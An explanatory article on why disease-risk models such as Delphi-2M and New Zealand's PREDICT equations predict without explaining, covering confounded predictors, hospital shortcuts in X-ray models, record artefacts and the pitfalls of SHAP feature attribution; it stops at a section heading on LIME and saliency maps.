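# Why disease-risk models predict without explaining, and how they can report their confidence and limits

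## What does it mean to predict disease without explaining it?

A disease-risk model uses facts about a person to estimate their chance of developing a disease within some period. Doctors use such models mainly to decide whom to treat before they become ill, since a drug that prevents heart attacks does more good for someone at high risk than for someone at low risk. The early models were short equations that doctors could solve with a calculator. Many newer ones come from machine learning, in which a computer program works out a formula from many past records, and that formula can contain millions of numbers. Such a model may rank patients well by risk without explaining their results or advising them on what to do.

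A *feature* is a fact that goes into a model, such as age, a blood test result or a past diagnosis. The adjustable numbers inside the model are its *parameters*, and *training* means setting them so that the predictions fit the records. A *risk factor* is any characteristic associated with a higher chance of disease, whether it causes the disease or only accompanies it.

### Delphi-2M

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases at once. Delphi-2M is a neural network, a program that passes its inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It predicts the next diagnosis from a series of earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of a word from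 the text before it.

The input is a list of events, each with the person's age when it happened. Most of the events are first diagnoses under ICD-10, the international catalogue of diseases, at a level of detail where type 2 diabetes is a single entry. The list also includes the person's sex and rough, three-level indicators of body mass index, smoking and drinking. Shmatko and colleagues scattered blank "no event" entries through each record, about one every five years, because a healthy young person's record can otherwise stay empty for a long time while the underlying risk changes. The input has no blood pressure readings, blood tests, prescriptions or genetic data, and it doesn't record repeat illness. Degui Zhi, a bioinformatics researcher in Houston, raised this last limit in Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop*, saying that how often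 someone has had an illness matters for what comes next.

The model outputs a rate per day for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If the rate for one disease is λ, the chance of a diagnosis within a year is 1 − exp(−365.25 × λ). The model assumes that each possible event has its own random waiting time and that the event with the shortest time happens next. The chance that a given disease comes next is therefore its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. A computer can also draw the next event and its date from these rates, add them to the record, and repeat the process to simulate a person's future medical history.

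The training data came from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million British volunteers. At each point in each record, the training program compared the model's prediction with the next event and the time until it occurred, then adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters. Shmatko and colleagues tried many sizes and found that about 2 million parameters suited the amount of data they had. Any link the model makes between diabetes and eye damage comes from diagnoses that occur together in the records, since nobody programmed in the fact that one can cause the other.

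The usual measure of how well a model predicts disease is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who went on to develop a disease than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the 100,639 UK Biobank participants whom Shmatko and colleagues had kept out of training, the AUC averaged about 0.76 across diseases. For predictions ten years ahead, it was 0.70. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because a new diagnosis often belongs to the same episode of illness as one made a few weeks earlier, which makes it easier to predict.

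A score of 0.76 was harder to reach than it looks because Shmatko and colleagues compared people only with others of the same sex and five-year age band, then averaged the results. In a group that mixed 50-year-olds with 80-year-olds, a model could score well on many diseases from age alone.

Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c, as might be expected of a model that doesn't use blood tests.

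Good results on one cohort can depend on features peculiar to that cohort, so Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model, without retraining, on the records of 1.93 million Danes. They used each person's history up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and checked the predictions against the diagnoses of 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, which should be compared with the 0.69 from a UK test with the same one-year gap rather than the 0.76 above. The Danish registers had no data on weight, smoking or drinking, so Delphi-2M ran without those inputs, which may explain some of the small drop.

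Even with an AUC around 0.7, predictions for any one person are very uncertain. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated futures for people from the age of 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% using age and sex alone. Twenty years into the simulation, fewer than 14% were correct.

### A risk score that fits on a page

*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients* (Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of the older kind. The study followed 401,752 New Zealanders aged 30 to 74 with no previous cardiovascular disease, and 15,386 of them had a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event. The resulting PREDICT equations, one for women and one for men, give the risk of a first event within five years. Health New Zealand runs a national risk-assessment service on algorithms that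 the University of Auckland published in 2018.

PREDICT uses 12 predictors: age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, smoking, family history, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), diabetes, systolic blood pressure, the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, and whether the patient takes drugs to lower blood pressure, to lower cholesterol or to prevent clots. It also has three interaction terms, which let the weight of one predictor depend on another. For example, diabetes raises the predicted risk proportionally more in younger people. The article prints all 19 coefficients for each sex.

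Pylypchuk and colleagues work through the example of a 55-year-old European woman with diabetes who used to smoke and lives in an area of moderate deprivation. Her systolic blood pressure is 135, her cholesterol ratio is 5, and she takes blood pressure tablets. The table gives each term of her sum, and the last column converts that term into a multiplier on the rate of cardiovascular events.

| Term | Amount added | Multiplies the rate by |
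|---|---|---|
| Age 55 (about a year below the women's average) | −0.086 | 0.92 |
| Deprivation | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Ex-smoker | 0.087 | 1.09 |
| Diabetes | 0.545 | 1.72 |
| Blood pressure 135 | 0.082 | 1.09 |
| Cholesterol ratio 5 | 0.156 | 1.17 |
| Takes blood pressure tablets | 0.340 | 1.40 |
| Age × diabetes | 0.025 | 1.03 |
| Age × blood pressure | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| Tablets × blood pressure | −0.026 | 0.97 |
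| **Total** | **1.128** | **3.09** |

The chance of going five years without an event is 98.32% for a European woman who is average on age, deprivation, blood pressure and cholesterol, has never smoked, has none of the listed conditions and takes none of the drugs. The patient's rate of events is 3.09 times as high, so her five-year risk is 1 − 0.9832^3.09, or 5.11%.

PREDICT scores 0.73 for both sexes on the C statistic, a version of the AUC for studies that follow people for different lengths of time. Comparing this with Delphi-2M's 0.76 doesn't show which model is better, because PREDICT's figure covers one group of diseases and mixes all ages from 30 to 74, while Delphi-2M's averages over hundreds of diseases and compares people of similar age.

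Another limit of the AUC is that it measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. The American Pooled Cohort Equations ranked the same New Zealanders nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.71, but overestimated the risk of the narrower set of events they predict by 62% in women and 41% in men. Researchers need to check separately for *calibration*, which is whether five in a hundred people given a 5% risk go on to have the event.

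### Three requests in one word

Suppose the woman in the example asks her doctor to explain the 5.11%. She could be asking for any of these:

- **Computation:** how did the model arrive at this number?
- **Association:** which facts about her go with higher risk?
- **Action:** what could she do that would lower the risk?

The table above uses PREDICT to complete the requested computation. In the model's arithmetic, the line for her blood pressure tablets, together with its interaction term, multiplies her rate by about 1.37.

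It also satisfies the association request, at least for this feature. Among New Zealand women with average blood pressure who were alike on the other predictors, those taking the tablets had a 40% higher rate of cardiovascular events than those who were not. This difference describes the patients in the cohort, and an insurer or a health planner could use it.

The line is dangerous as advice. Changing "takes tablets" to "does not" in the equation, with everything else the same, lowers her predicted risk from 5.1% to about 3.8%, so a patient who followed it would stop taking the tablets. The prediction falls because doctors prescribe these drugs to people they already consider at risk, and taking them is therefore a sign of trouble that the other predictors only partly capture. *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this error by refitting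 PREDICT to a newer version of the cohort. Among patients with untreated high blood pressure, switching the medication input on, with nothing else changed, multiplied the predicted risk by 1.41 on average. In the published trial evidence used for comparison, the drugs multiplied risk by 0.73, a reduction of about a quarter. If that ratio holds for the woman in the example, stopping her tablets would raise her risk to roughly 7%, rather than lower it to the 3.8% the equation gives.

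So a model can be fully open to inspection and still mislead anyone who wants to know what to do. One of these requests can also be met without another in other cases. Age is among the strongest predictors in PREDICT, but no action follows from it. Delphi-2M doesn't use blood pressure readings or cholesterol results, so even a perfect account of its computation would leave them out, although both are associated with higher cardiovascular risk in the New Zealand data. And a trial can establish that a drug prevents heart attacks without any risk model.

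The computation request is hard to meet for Delphi-2M. Someone with the trained model could print out every multiplication behind a prediction, but the printout would involve 2.2 million parameters, and no line would read "multiply by 1.72 for diabetes". Such a model is a *black-box model*, a term that covers both models whose owners keep the workings secret and models whose workings are visible but too complex to follow. Shmatko and colleagues got further with the association request by using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. They also found that some of the model's associations come from the way UK Biobank assembled its records and have little to do with disease. On the action request, they caution against treating the model's dependencies as causes that a patient or doctor could use to change the future.

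### Readable models and explanations after the fact

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into its output. PREDICT is highly interpretable because its equation shows how each risk estimate is calculated, so no second tool is needed to explain it. This also helps when adapting the model for another country, where the original ethnicity and deprivation categories seldom fit. *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* identifies PREDICT as the only equation that Australia could directly modify to fit its own population.

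A *post-hoc explanation* of a prediction comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. SHAP is one such method. Another fits a small, readable model to the black box's behaviour on inputs close to one patient's, and uses that as the explanation. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, point out that feature-importance scores show which features a prediction depends on but not how the model uses them. They would count such scores as evidence for an explanation, not as an explanation on their own. This use of "explanation" is stricter than most of the field's, but it fits the distinction between computation and association well.

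Merry and colleagues also wrote a full explanation of PREDICT, with one claim for each predictor, further claims for how the predictors combine, and evidence for each claim. They drafted it with generative AI and then checked it by hand against the original publications. One claim still contains a small error. It says that ex-smokers keep a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the published coefficients give 9% for women and 8% for men, figures that Merry and colleagues print just below the claim. Because PREDICT is interpretable, anyone with the table of coefficients can catch the error in a minute. Delphi-2M has no comparable table. A wrong post-hoc explanation of one of its predictions could sound just as plausible, and finding the mistake would take further experiments on the model.

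Merry and colleagues add that an explanation has to suit its audience and purpose, so a list of log-hazard coefficients that satisfies a statistician may be useless to the patient. They also note that an explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong about the world. The table above would be just as easy to read if Pylypchuk and colleagues had fitted their equation to bad data.

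## Why are accurate models hard to read, and what can that hide?

Statisticians chose the simple form that makes PREDICT readable. People who train a neural network choose only the inputs, the size of the network and the measure of error, and the training program determines the rest. The trained network can be hard to follow for several reasons, some of which have little to do with its size.

### Sources of opacity

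Training usually rewards only accurate prediction, so it does not favour parameters that are easy to read over equally accurate ones that are hard to read.

In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) built a network to predict which patients would die, need intensive care or develop severe complications, and they aimed for the highest possible AUC. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so they devised a method that trained the network to rank patients without requiring correct probabilities. They also trained it to predict more than two dozen other things, such as length of stay and the hospital bill, because calculations that help with those might also help with the main task. The final model averaged ten such networks, each with 15,104 weights (the parameters that multiply a network's inputs). Together,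 the ranking method and the extra predictions raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.863, a gain too small to distinguish from chance on 686 test patients. They also produced a network whose internal calculations served many purposes at once.

Even without such techniques, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. PREDICT allows for this in three of the 66 pairs that its 12 predictors could form. A model with 46 features has 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three. Delphi-2M's 1,256 diagnoses could form 788,140 pairs.

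A statistician can choose a few pairs of features and list a coefficient for each pair, but a neural network has no such list. Each of its internal units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Suppose a unit outputs zero until its total passes 1, and then outputs the amount above 1. If two features add 0.6 each, either one alone has no effect, but both together produce 0.2. The effect of each feature therefore depends on the other. In a real network, this dependence can involve dozens of inputs, and it recurs in the next layer, which takes these outputs as its inputs.

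Even a small neural network can be hard to read. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) included a network with eight internal units and about 600 weights, few enough to print on a page or two. The researchers still listed its black-box nature as a weakness, because it was difficult to see what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

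A network often has no single unit that stands for diabetes, so someone trying to understand the model can't just find that unit and watch what it does. A network can store more concepts than it has units by representing each concept as a pattern across several units, which is called *superposition*. Delphi-2M, for example, represents each of its 1,258 possible events as a list of 120 numbers, so it has too few numbers to give each event its own.

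A case with two units and three concepts shows how this can work:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the activity of the two units by that concept's pattern and adds the results. If only A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C each give −0.5. Setting negative results to zero leaves only A. If A and B are present together, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for A and B both give 0.5, half what each would give alone. The arrangement works well when concepts rarely occur together, which suits diagnoses because most of a thousand possible ones are absent from any one person's record. But someone who looked only at unit 1 would find it active, positively or negatively, for all three concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,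 2022) found that small networks develop arrangements of this kind during training when the features they have to store are rare enough. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features, to try to separate such patterns.

Other models are unreadable because their owners keep them secret. MediQual, the company that supplied most of the pneumonia records discussed below, had collected them to compare death rates between hospitals. It adjusted those rates for how ill the patients were, using a proprietary classification system. Publishing a secret model would make it readable if it is as simple as PREDICT, but a network would still be hard to read after its weights were published, because of superposition.

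### Signals without a name

An image model is also hard to read because its inputs are the brightness and colour of individual pixels, and doctors may have no word for the pattern it finds in them.

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. In 2021, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues came close to that result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, using software that trains a network without requiring the user to program.

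A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes a network that Korot and colleagues used to tell men from women in retinal photographs. They used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank and reached an AUC of 0.93. The network classified 86.5% of people correctly, but this fell to 78.6% on photographs from another source, so some of what it used was probably peculiar to the UK Biobank images. The area around the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, mattered most to its predictions, but that doesn't show what differs there between men and women.

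Researchers have since identified some of the retinal differences between men and women. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which the same team measured known features of the retina in young adults: the paths of the blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the colours around it. A simple statistical model using only these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78. Women tended to have a more oval disc, more green and blue in the image, and one of the main arteries closer to the fovea. The networks' higher AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97 suggest that other differences remain unidentified, but the studies used different people and photographs, so the gap doesn't measure how much is missing.

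Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found a signal that has been harder to identify. They trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from medical scans. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) notes that nobody had known this was possible. Gichoya and colleagues tested some obvious explanations, but body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 and the diseases present in the images with an AUC of 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The networks also kept much of their accuracy when the researchers filtered out fine detail or broad shapes from the images.

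Removing race from a patient's file therefore doesn't remove it from the X-ray, and a doctor checking the image has no visible sign of race to look for. A network trained to detect disease could use this information if race and disease are associated in the training data, though this doesn't prove that it will.

### The pneumonia decision

The best-known case of a model's opacity affecting a medical decision comes from the mid-1990s. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, since home treatment was much cheaper and usually more comfortable for people with mild cases. A doctor unsure whether to admit a patient would consult a model of that patient's risk. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues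 (1995) wrote that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper.

One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All 14,199 were inpatients, so the records couldn't show how similar people would have fared at home. In the 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues said they had to assume that anyone with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have tested this assumption, but they considered such a trial unethical because it would have left some severely ill people at home.

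They compared eight methods, including neural networks, logistic regression (a standard statistical method that, like PREDICT, adds up weighted features), and a program that learned if-then rules. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. A typical set of about 200 rules is a lot to read, but a doctor can judge each rule separately.

On one of the pneumonia datasets, this program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a model that used it to decide admissions could have sent people with asthma home, without the care that had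 kept their death rate low. An account in the North Carolina Medical Journal adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner when they notice symptoms. In both explanations, the death rate was lower because of how patients or hospitals responded to the asthma, which itself gave no protection.

The asthma rule was easy to notice because the rule-based program had written it out. Nobody could read a rule from the neural networks trained on the same problem. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the networks had "certainly" learned it too. They don't report observing it in a network, but the inference is reasonable because the networks had the asthma feature and would have reduced their errors by using it. The researchers could have tested this by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some records and checking whether the predicted risk fell.

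Such a test would have settled the question about asthma. Caruana and colleagues also list several ways they could have repaired the networks, such as leaving out the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they decided against using the networks because other, similar patterns might have gone unnoticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. Testing a network one feature at a time finds only the problems someone thinks to test for, and it can miss a pattern that appears only in a combination of features.

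The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the same 14,199 patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again.

The choice had a cost in accuracy, though the usual account probably overstates it. Caruana and colleagues give AUCs of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and a difference of only about 0.02 on the other. The larger gap matches the results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 for a different group of 2,287 patients, who included people treated at home. That study tested each method with training sets of several sizes:

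| Method | AUC, 800 training patients | AUC, 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Rule-based system | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression unexpectedly got worse when it had twice as much data. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way they selected its variables may be why, so much of the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 may reflect one poorly fitted regression. The rule-based system, which people could read, was not significantly worse than the best network. In the 1997 comparison, the methods were so close that the researchers estimated they would need at least 27,000 more patients to show that any of the others differed from logistic regression.

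They still had reasons to want the best network. In the 2005 study, it recommended admitting 42.6% of the 686 test patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59.2%. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a similar reduction across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars, though they called the estimate preliminary. They still saw the network as a possible aid for clinicians. The estimate assumed that hospital patients whom the network would have sent home would have had the same outcomes there. The network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, including 132 whom doctors had admitted. If any of the 132 did well because of intensive treatment, as the asthmatic patients had, the assumption would be wrong for them.

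The story of the asthma rule rests mainly on the recollection of Rich Caruana, who worked on the project as a graduate student and published the account about twenty years later. Neither the 1995 paper on the rule-based system nor the 1997 comparison prints the rule. In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana claimed that every model trained on medical data "has learned a half a dozen things which are wrong", by which he meant true of the data but wrong for the model's purpose. He builds readable models himself and gave no count to support the claim, but the next cases show that the problem extends well beyond pneumonia and asthma.

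### Hospital shortcuts in X-rays

The asthma pattern concerned the patients and their treatment, but a model can also learn a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts well in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as which hospital made the record.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, showed how strong such a shortcut can be. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ignoring the lungs and simply scoring every Mount Sinai patient higher than every NIH patient would have given an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images.

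A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to do that, and it identified the correct hospital more than 99.9% of the time. Maps of the image areas that influenced the network most showed that the corners mattered a great deal. One clue was a small metal marker that X-ray technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Zech and colleagues couldn't say exactly how much of the original score came from recognising the hospital, because the Indiana patients and images differed in other ways too. But an AUC of 0.93 is much less impressive when predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives 0.86. Testing on more images from Mount Sinai and the NIH would not have exposed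 the problem, because the shortcut works just as well on them.

Scans still carry this sort of information. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), a review of work from 2023 to 2025, describes a study in which networks judged how aggressive a cancer was from 5,478 prostate MRI examinations at 13 European centres. The scanners came from Siemens, Philips and GE, and some centres used a coil inside the rectum to improve the image. The AUC fell by 0.05 on average when the researchers trained a network on images from one manufacturer or protocol and tested it on images from another.

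A network can show this kind of drop without having taken a shortcut, because the real signs of cancer it learned may look different on another machine. This is a case of distribution shift, in which the data a model is used on differ from its training data. Telling the two explanations apart takes a further experiment, such as checking whether the network can identify the scanner and whether the cancers in the training data were more aggressive on some machines than on others.

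### Hospital records in Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M's training records reflect how UK Biobank collected them. The diagnoses come from participants' own reports, general practitioners, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. Self-reports and general practice records contain mostly common conditions, while hospital records supply most of the severe ones. Not every source was available for every participant or period.

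Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned these gaps. For example, hospitals supplied 93% of the diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, and Delphi-2M predicted a rate 8 times as high in people who had any other hospital record as in people without one. For diseases that appeared only in hospital records, it predicted rates that were on average 10 times as high in people whose history included another hospital diagnosis.

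Missing records alone could produce an effect of this size. Two groups of people could have the same risk of septicaemia, but only the first might have hospital records in the database. If 93% of diagnoses come from hospitals, the second group would have about 7 recorded cases for every 100 in the first. A model trained on these records would predict a rate 14 times as high for the first group, and its predictions would match the data. It could place a person in the first group from any hospital diagnosis, even for something minor.

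Part of the real difference must be medical, since people who have been in hospital tend to be less healthy than people who haven't. Shmatko and colleagues say that some of the associations may reflect genuine links between diseases, while others appear to be artefacts of incomplete records. The factor of 8 includes both, and they don't give separate figures.

The researchers found the problem by sorting diagnoses by the source of their records. They compared the predicted rates of each disease before and after a person's first hospital diagnosis. The increase was larger for diseases with a higher share of records from hospitals. They also rearranged their table of SHAP values for pairs of diagnoses, grouping diseases by the source of most of their records. Diseases from the same source had more influence on one another. In the usual arrangement by type of illness, a reader could mistake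 the same numbers for medical findings. The check was possible because UK Biobank records the source of each diagnosis, and because the researchers thought to use it.

UK Biobank's data also contain no deaths before recruitment, because volunteers had to be alive to join, and most joined between the ages of 40 and 70. The recorded death rate therefore jumps from zero when people join. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model may link the jump to unrelated facts recorded at the same time, such as body mass index. Diseases that often kill, such as cancers, are also underrepresented in the years before recruitment, because only survivors could enrol.

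The Danish test results suggest indirectly that most of Delphi-2M's ability to rank patients doesn't depend on the hospital artefact. Denmark's patient register covers hospital contacts across the whole country, so a hospital diagnosis there doesn't indicate which patients have hospital records in the database. The model's average AUC was still only 0.02 lower than in the comparable British test. The average covers hundreds of diseases, though, so the drop for septicaemia could still be large, and AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted rates were too high.

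## Can feature attribution name a patient's risk factors?

A doctor who sees a high estimate from Delphi-2M might want a list of the diagnoses behind it. *Feature attribution* produces such a list by dividing one prediction among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP. It is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to share a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

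SHAP can show which facts a model's estimate depends on. The amounts are harder to interpret, and a small example shows why.

### Sharing out 16 points

Suppose a model uses only smoking and high blood pressure. It gives a risk of 4% to someone with neither, 10% to someone who only smokes, 6% to someone with only high blood pressure, and 20% to someone with both. The risk with both is 16 percentage points higher than with neither, and SHAP divides those points between the two factors.

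The amount each factor adds depends on which comes first. SHAP tries both orders and takes the average:

| Order | Smoking adds | High blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 10 − 4 = 6 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Blood pressure first | 20 − 6 = 14 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| **Average** | **10** | **6** |

For a model with M features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

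S is a group of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to the model's output when it joins S. With two features, each of the two groups has a weight of one half, as in the table.

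The patient's high blood pressure therefore gets 6 points of the gap between 20% and 4%. Without high blood pressure, the patient's modelled risk would fall by 10 points, from 20% to 10%. For a non-smoker, high blood pressure adds 2 points. Nobody's risk in this model changes by 6 points when their blood pressure changes.

The difference comes from how the factors combine. Smoking alone adds 6 points and high blood pressure alone adds 2. The other 8 of the 16 points appear only when both are present. SHAP assigns half of those 8 points to each factor. Removing either factor removes all 8, so the effects of the two removals, 14 and 10 points, add up to more than the 16-point total.

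Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing a prediction meets three requirements. The amounts must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's amount must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof takes v(S) as given for every group, so it leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent.

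The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Two features have four combinations, but 38 have about 275 billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for this, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on the sampled combinations.

### What the patient is compared with

Most models can't accept a blank where a blood pressure reading should be, so the software treats a feature as absent by putting another value in its place. The starting value, or *baseline*, is the model's output when every feature has been replaced this way.

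The example used a person with neither factor as its baseline, but many SHAP analyses start from the average prediction in a population. Suppose 40 of every 100 people have both factors, 40 have neither, 10 only smoke and 10 only have high blood pressure. The average prediction is then 11.2%. There are two common ways to fill in an absent feature.

One is to draw its value from the whole population. If smoking is present and blood pressure is absent, half of the draws have high blood pressure, and the average prediction is 15%. The other is to draw from people who match the patient on the features that are present. Of the 50 smokers, 40 have high blood pressure, so the average is 18%. The same patient and the same model can therefore give all of these results:

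| Baseline and filling method | Starting risk | Smoking | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with neither factor | 4% | 10 | 6 |
| The same patient without high blood pressure | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Population average, filled from everyone | 11.2% | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Population average, filled from matching people | 11.2% | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Every row adds up to 20%, and none contains an error. The second row gives the effect of removing high blood pressure, but only because its baseline was chosen for that purpose.

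Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by drawing feature values from people who match the patient, but to simplify the calculation they assume that features are independent, which amounts to drawing from everyone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which medical features seldom are.

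Drawing from everyone creates patients who can't exist, such as a man with a complication of pregnancy, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Drawing from matching people can credit a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model gives smokers a risk of 14% and everyone else 4%, and the records also show who carries a lighter, which the model doesn't use. If carrying a lighter is as closely correlated with smoking as high blood pressure was in the example above, a smoker with a lighter gets 3.5 percentage points for smoking and 1.5 for the lighter.

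Even with a fixed baseline, two models that make the same predictions can give different attributions when features carry the same information. Suppose two blood tests always agree. One model adds 6 points of risk for an abnormal result on the first test and ignores the second, while another adds 3 points for an abnormal result on each. Both models give every patient the same prediction. But for a patient with abnormal results, compared with a baseline patient without them, the tests' attributions are 6 and 0 in the first model and 3 and 3 in the second. A third feature worth 4 points would rank second in the first model and first in the second, so a risk factor can rank lower because the records measure it twice.

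### Delphi-2M's attributions

To treat a diagnosis as absent from a Delphi-2M record, Shmatko and colleagues replaced it with a blank "no event" entry, which the model had seen in training. Sex had no blank entry, so they switched it to the opposite sex. An attribution to being male is therefore a comparison with being female, and some of the altered records must have combined one sex with diagnoses found only in the other.

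They calculated the attributions on the logarithm of the predicted rate. Adding on this scale multiplies the rate itself, so each diagnosis gets a factor, such as "doubles the rate", instead of a number of percentage points. The smoker with high blood pressure has a fivefold increase, which divides into factors of about 2.9 for smoking and 1.7 for high blood pressure.

One of the patients was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer at 68. Just before the diagnosis, Delphi-2M estimated the patient's risk of this cancer at 19 times the comparison level, and SHAP attributed the increase to earlier diagnoses of digestive diseases. Once the cancer was on the record, it raised the predicted rate of death almost ten thousandfold.

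The 19-fold figure is somewhat useful to a doctor because it shows which part of the record the estimate depends on. But it is a ratio, and 19 times a very small risk can still be small. It also doesn't show why the digestive diagnoses matter. They might be diseases that make the cancer more likely, early symptoms of an undiagnosed cancer, or the results of tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected it. The last two are realistic possibilities because the estimate dates from just before the cancer diagnosis.

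They also averaged the attributions over records kept out of training to see how 778 diagnoses and other inputs influenced one another. Most influences raised the rate of another disease, and the strongest were usually between diseases of the same broad type. Mental disorders formed one cluster, and conditions of pregnancy and childbirth formed another. As one would expect, the pregnancy cluster had disappeared after ten years, while the links among mental disorders remained.

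The influence of one disease on another was often about as strong as the reverse. Shmatko and colleagues trace this to the model storing diagnoses near one another when they occur close together in time. A large attribution from disease A to disease B is therefore poor evidence that A leads to B. The same averages contained the effects of missing hospital records described earlier, and an individual attribution cannot be used to separate those effects from medical ones.

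Some of the findings have support from outside the model. According to the attributions, a cancer diagnosis raises the rate of death for years, while the effect of septicaemia fades quickly. Shmatko and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared people who had each diagnosis with people of the same age and sex, using a standard statistical estimate that doesn't involve Delphi-2M. This confirms the association in UK Biobank's records, which is a stronger result than the attribution alone.

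### LIME, saliency maps and disagreement

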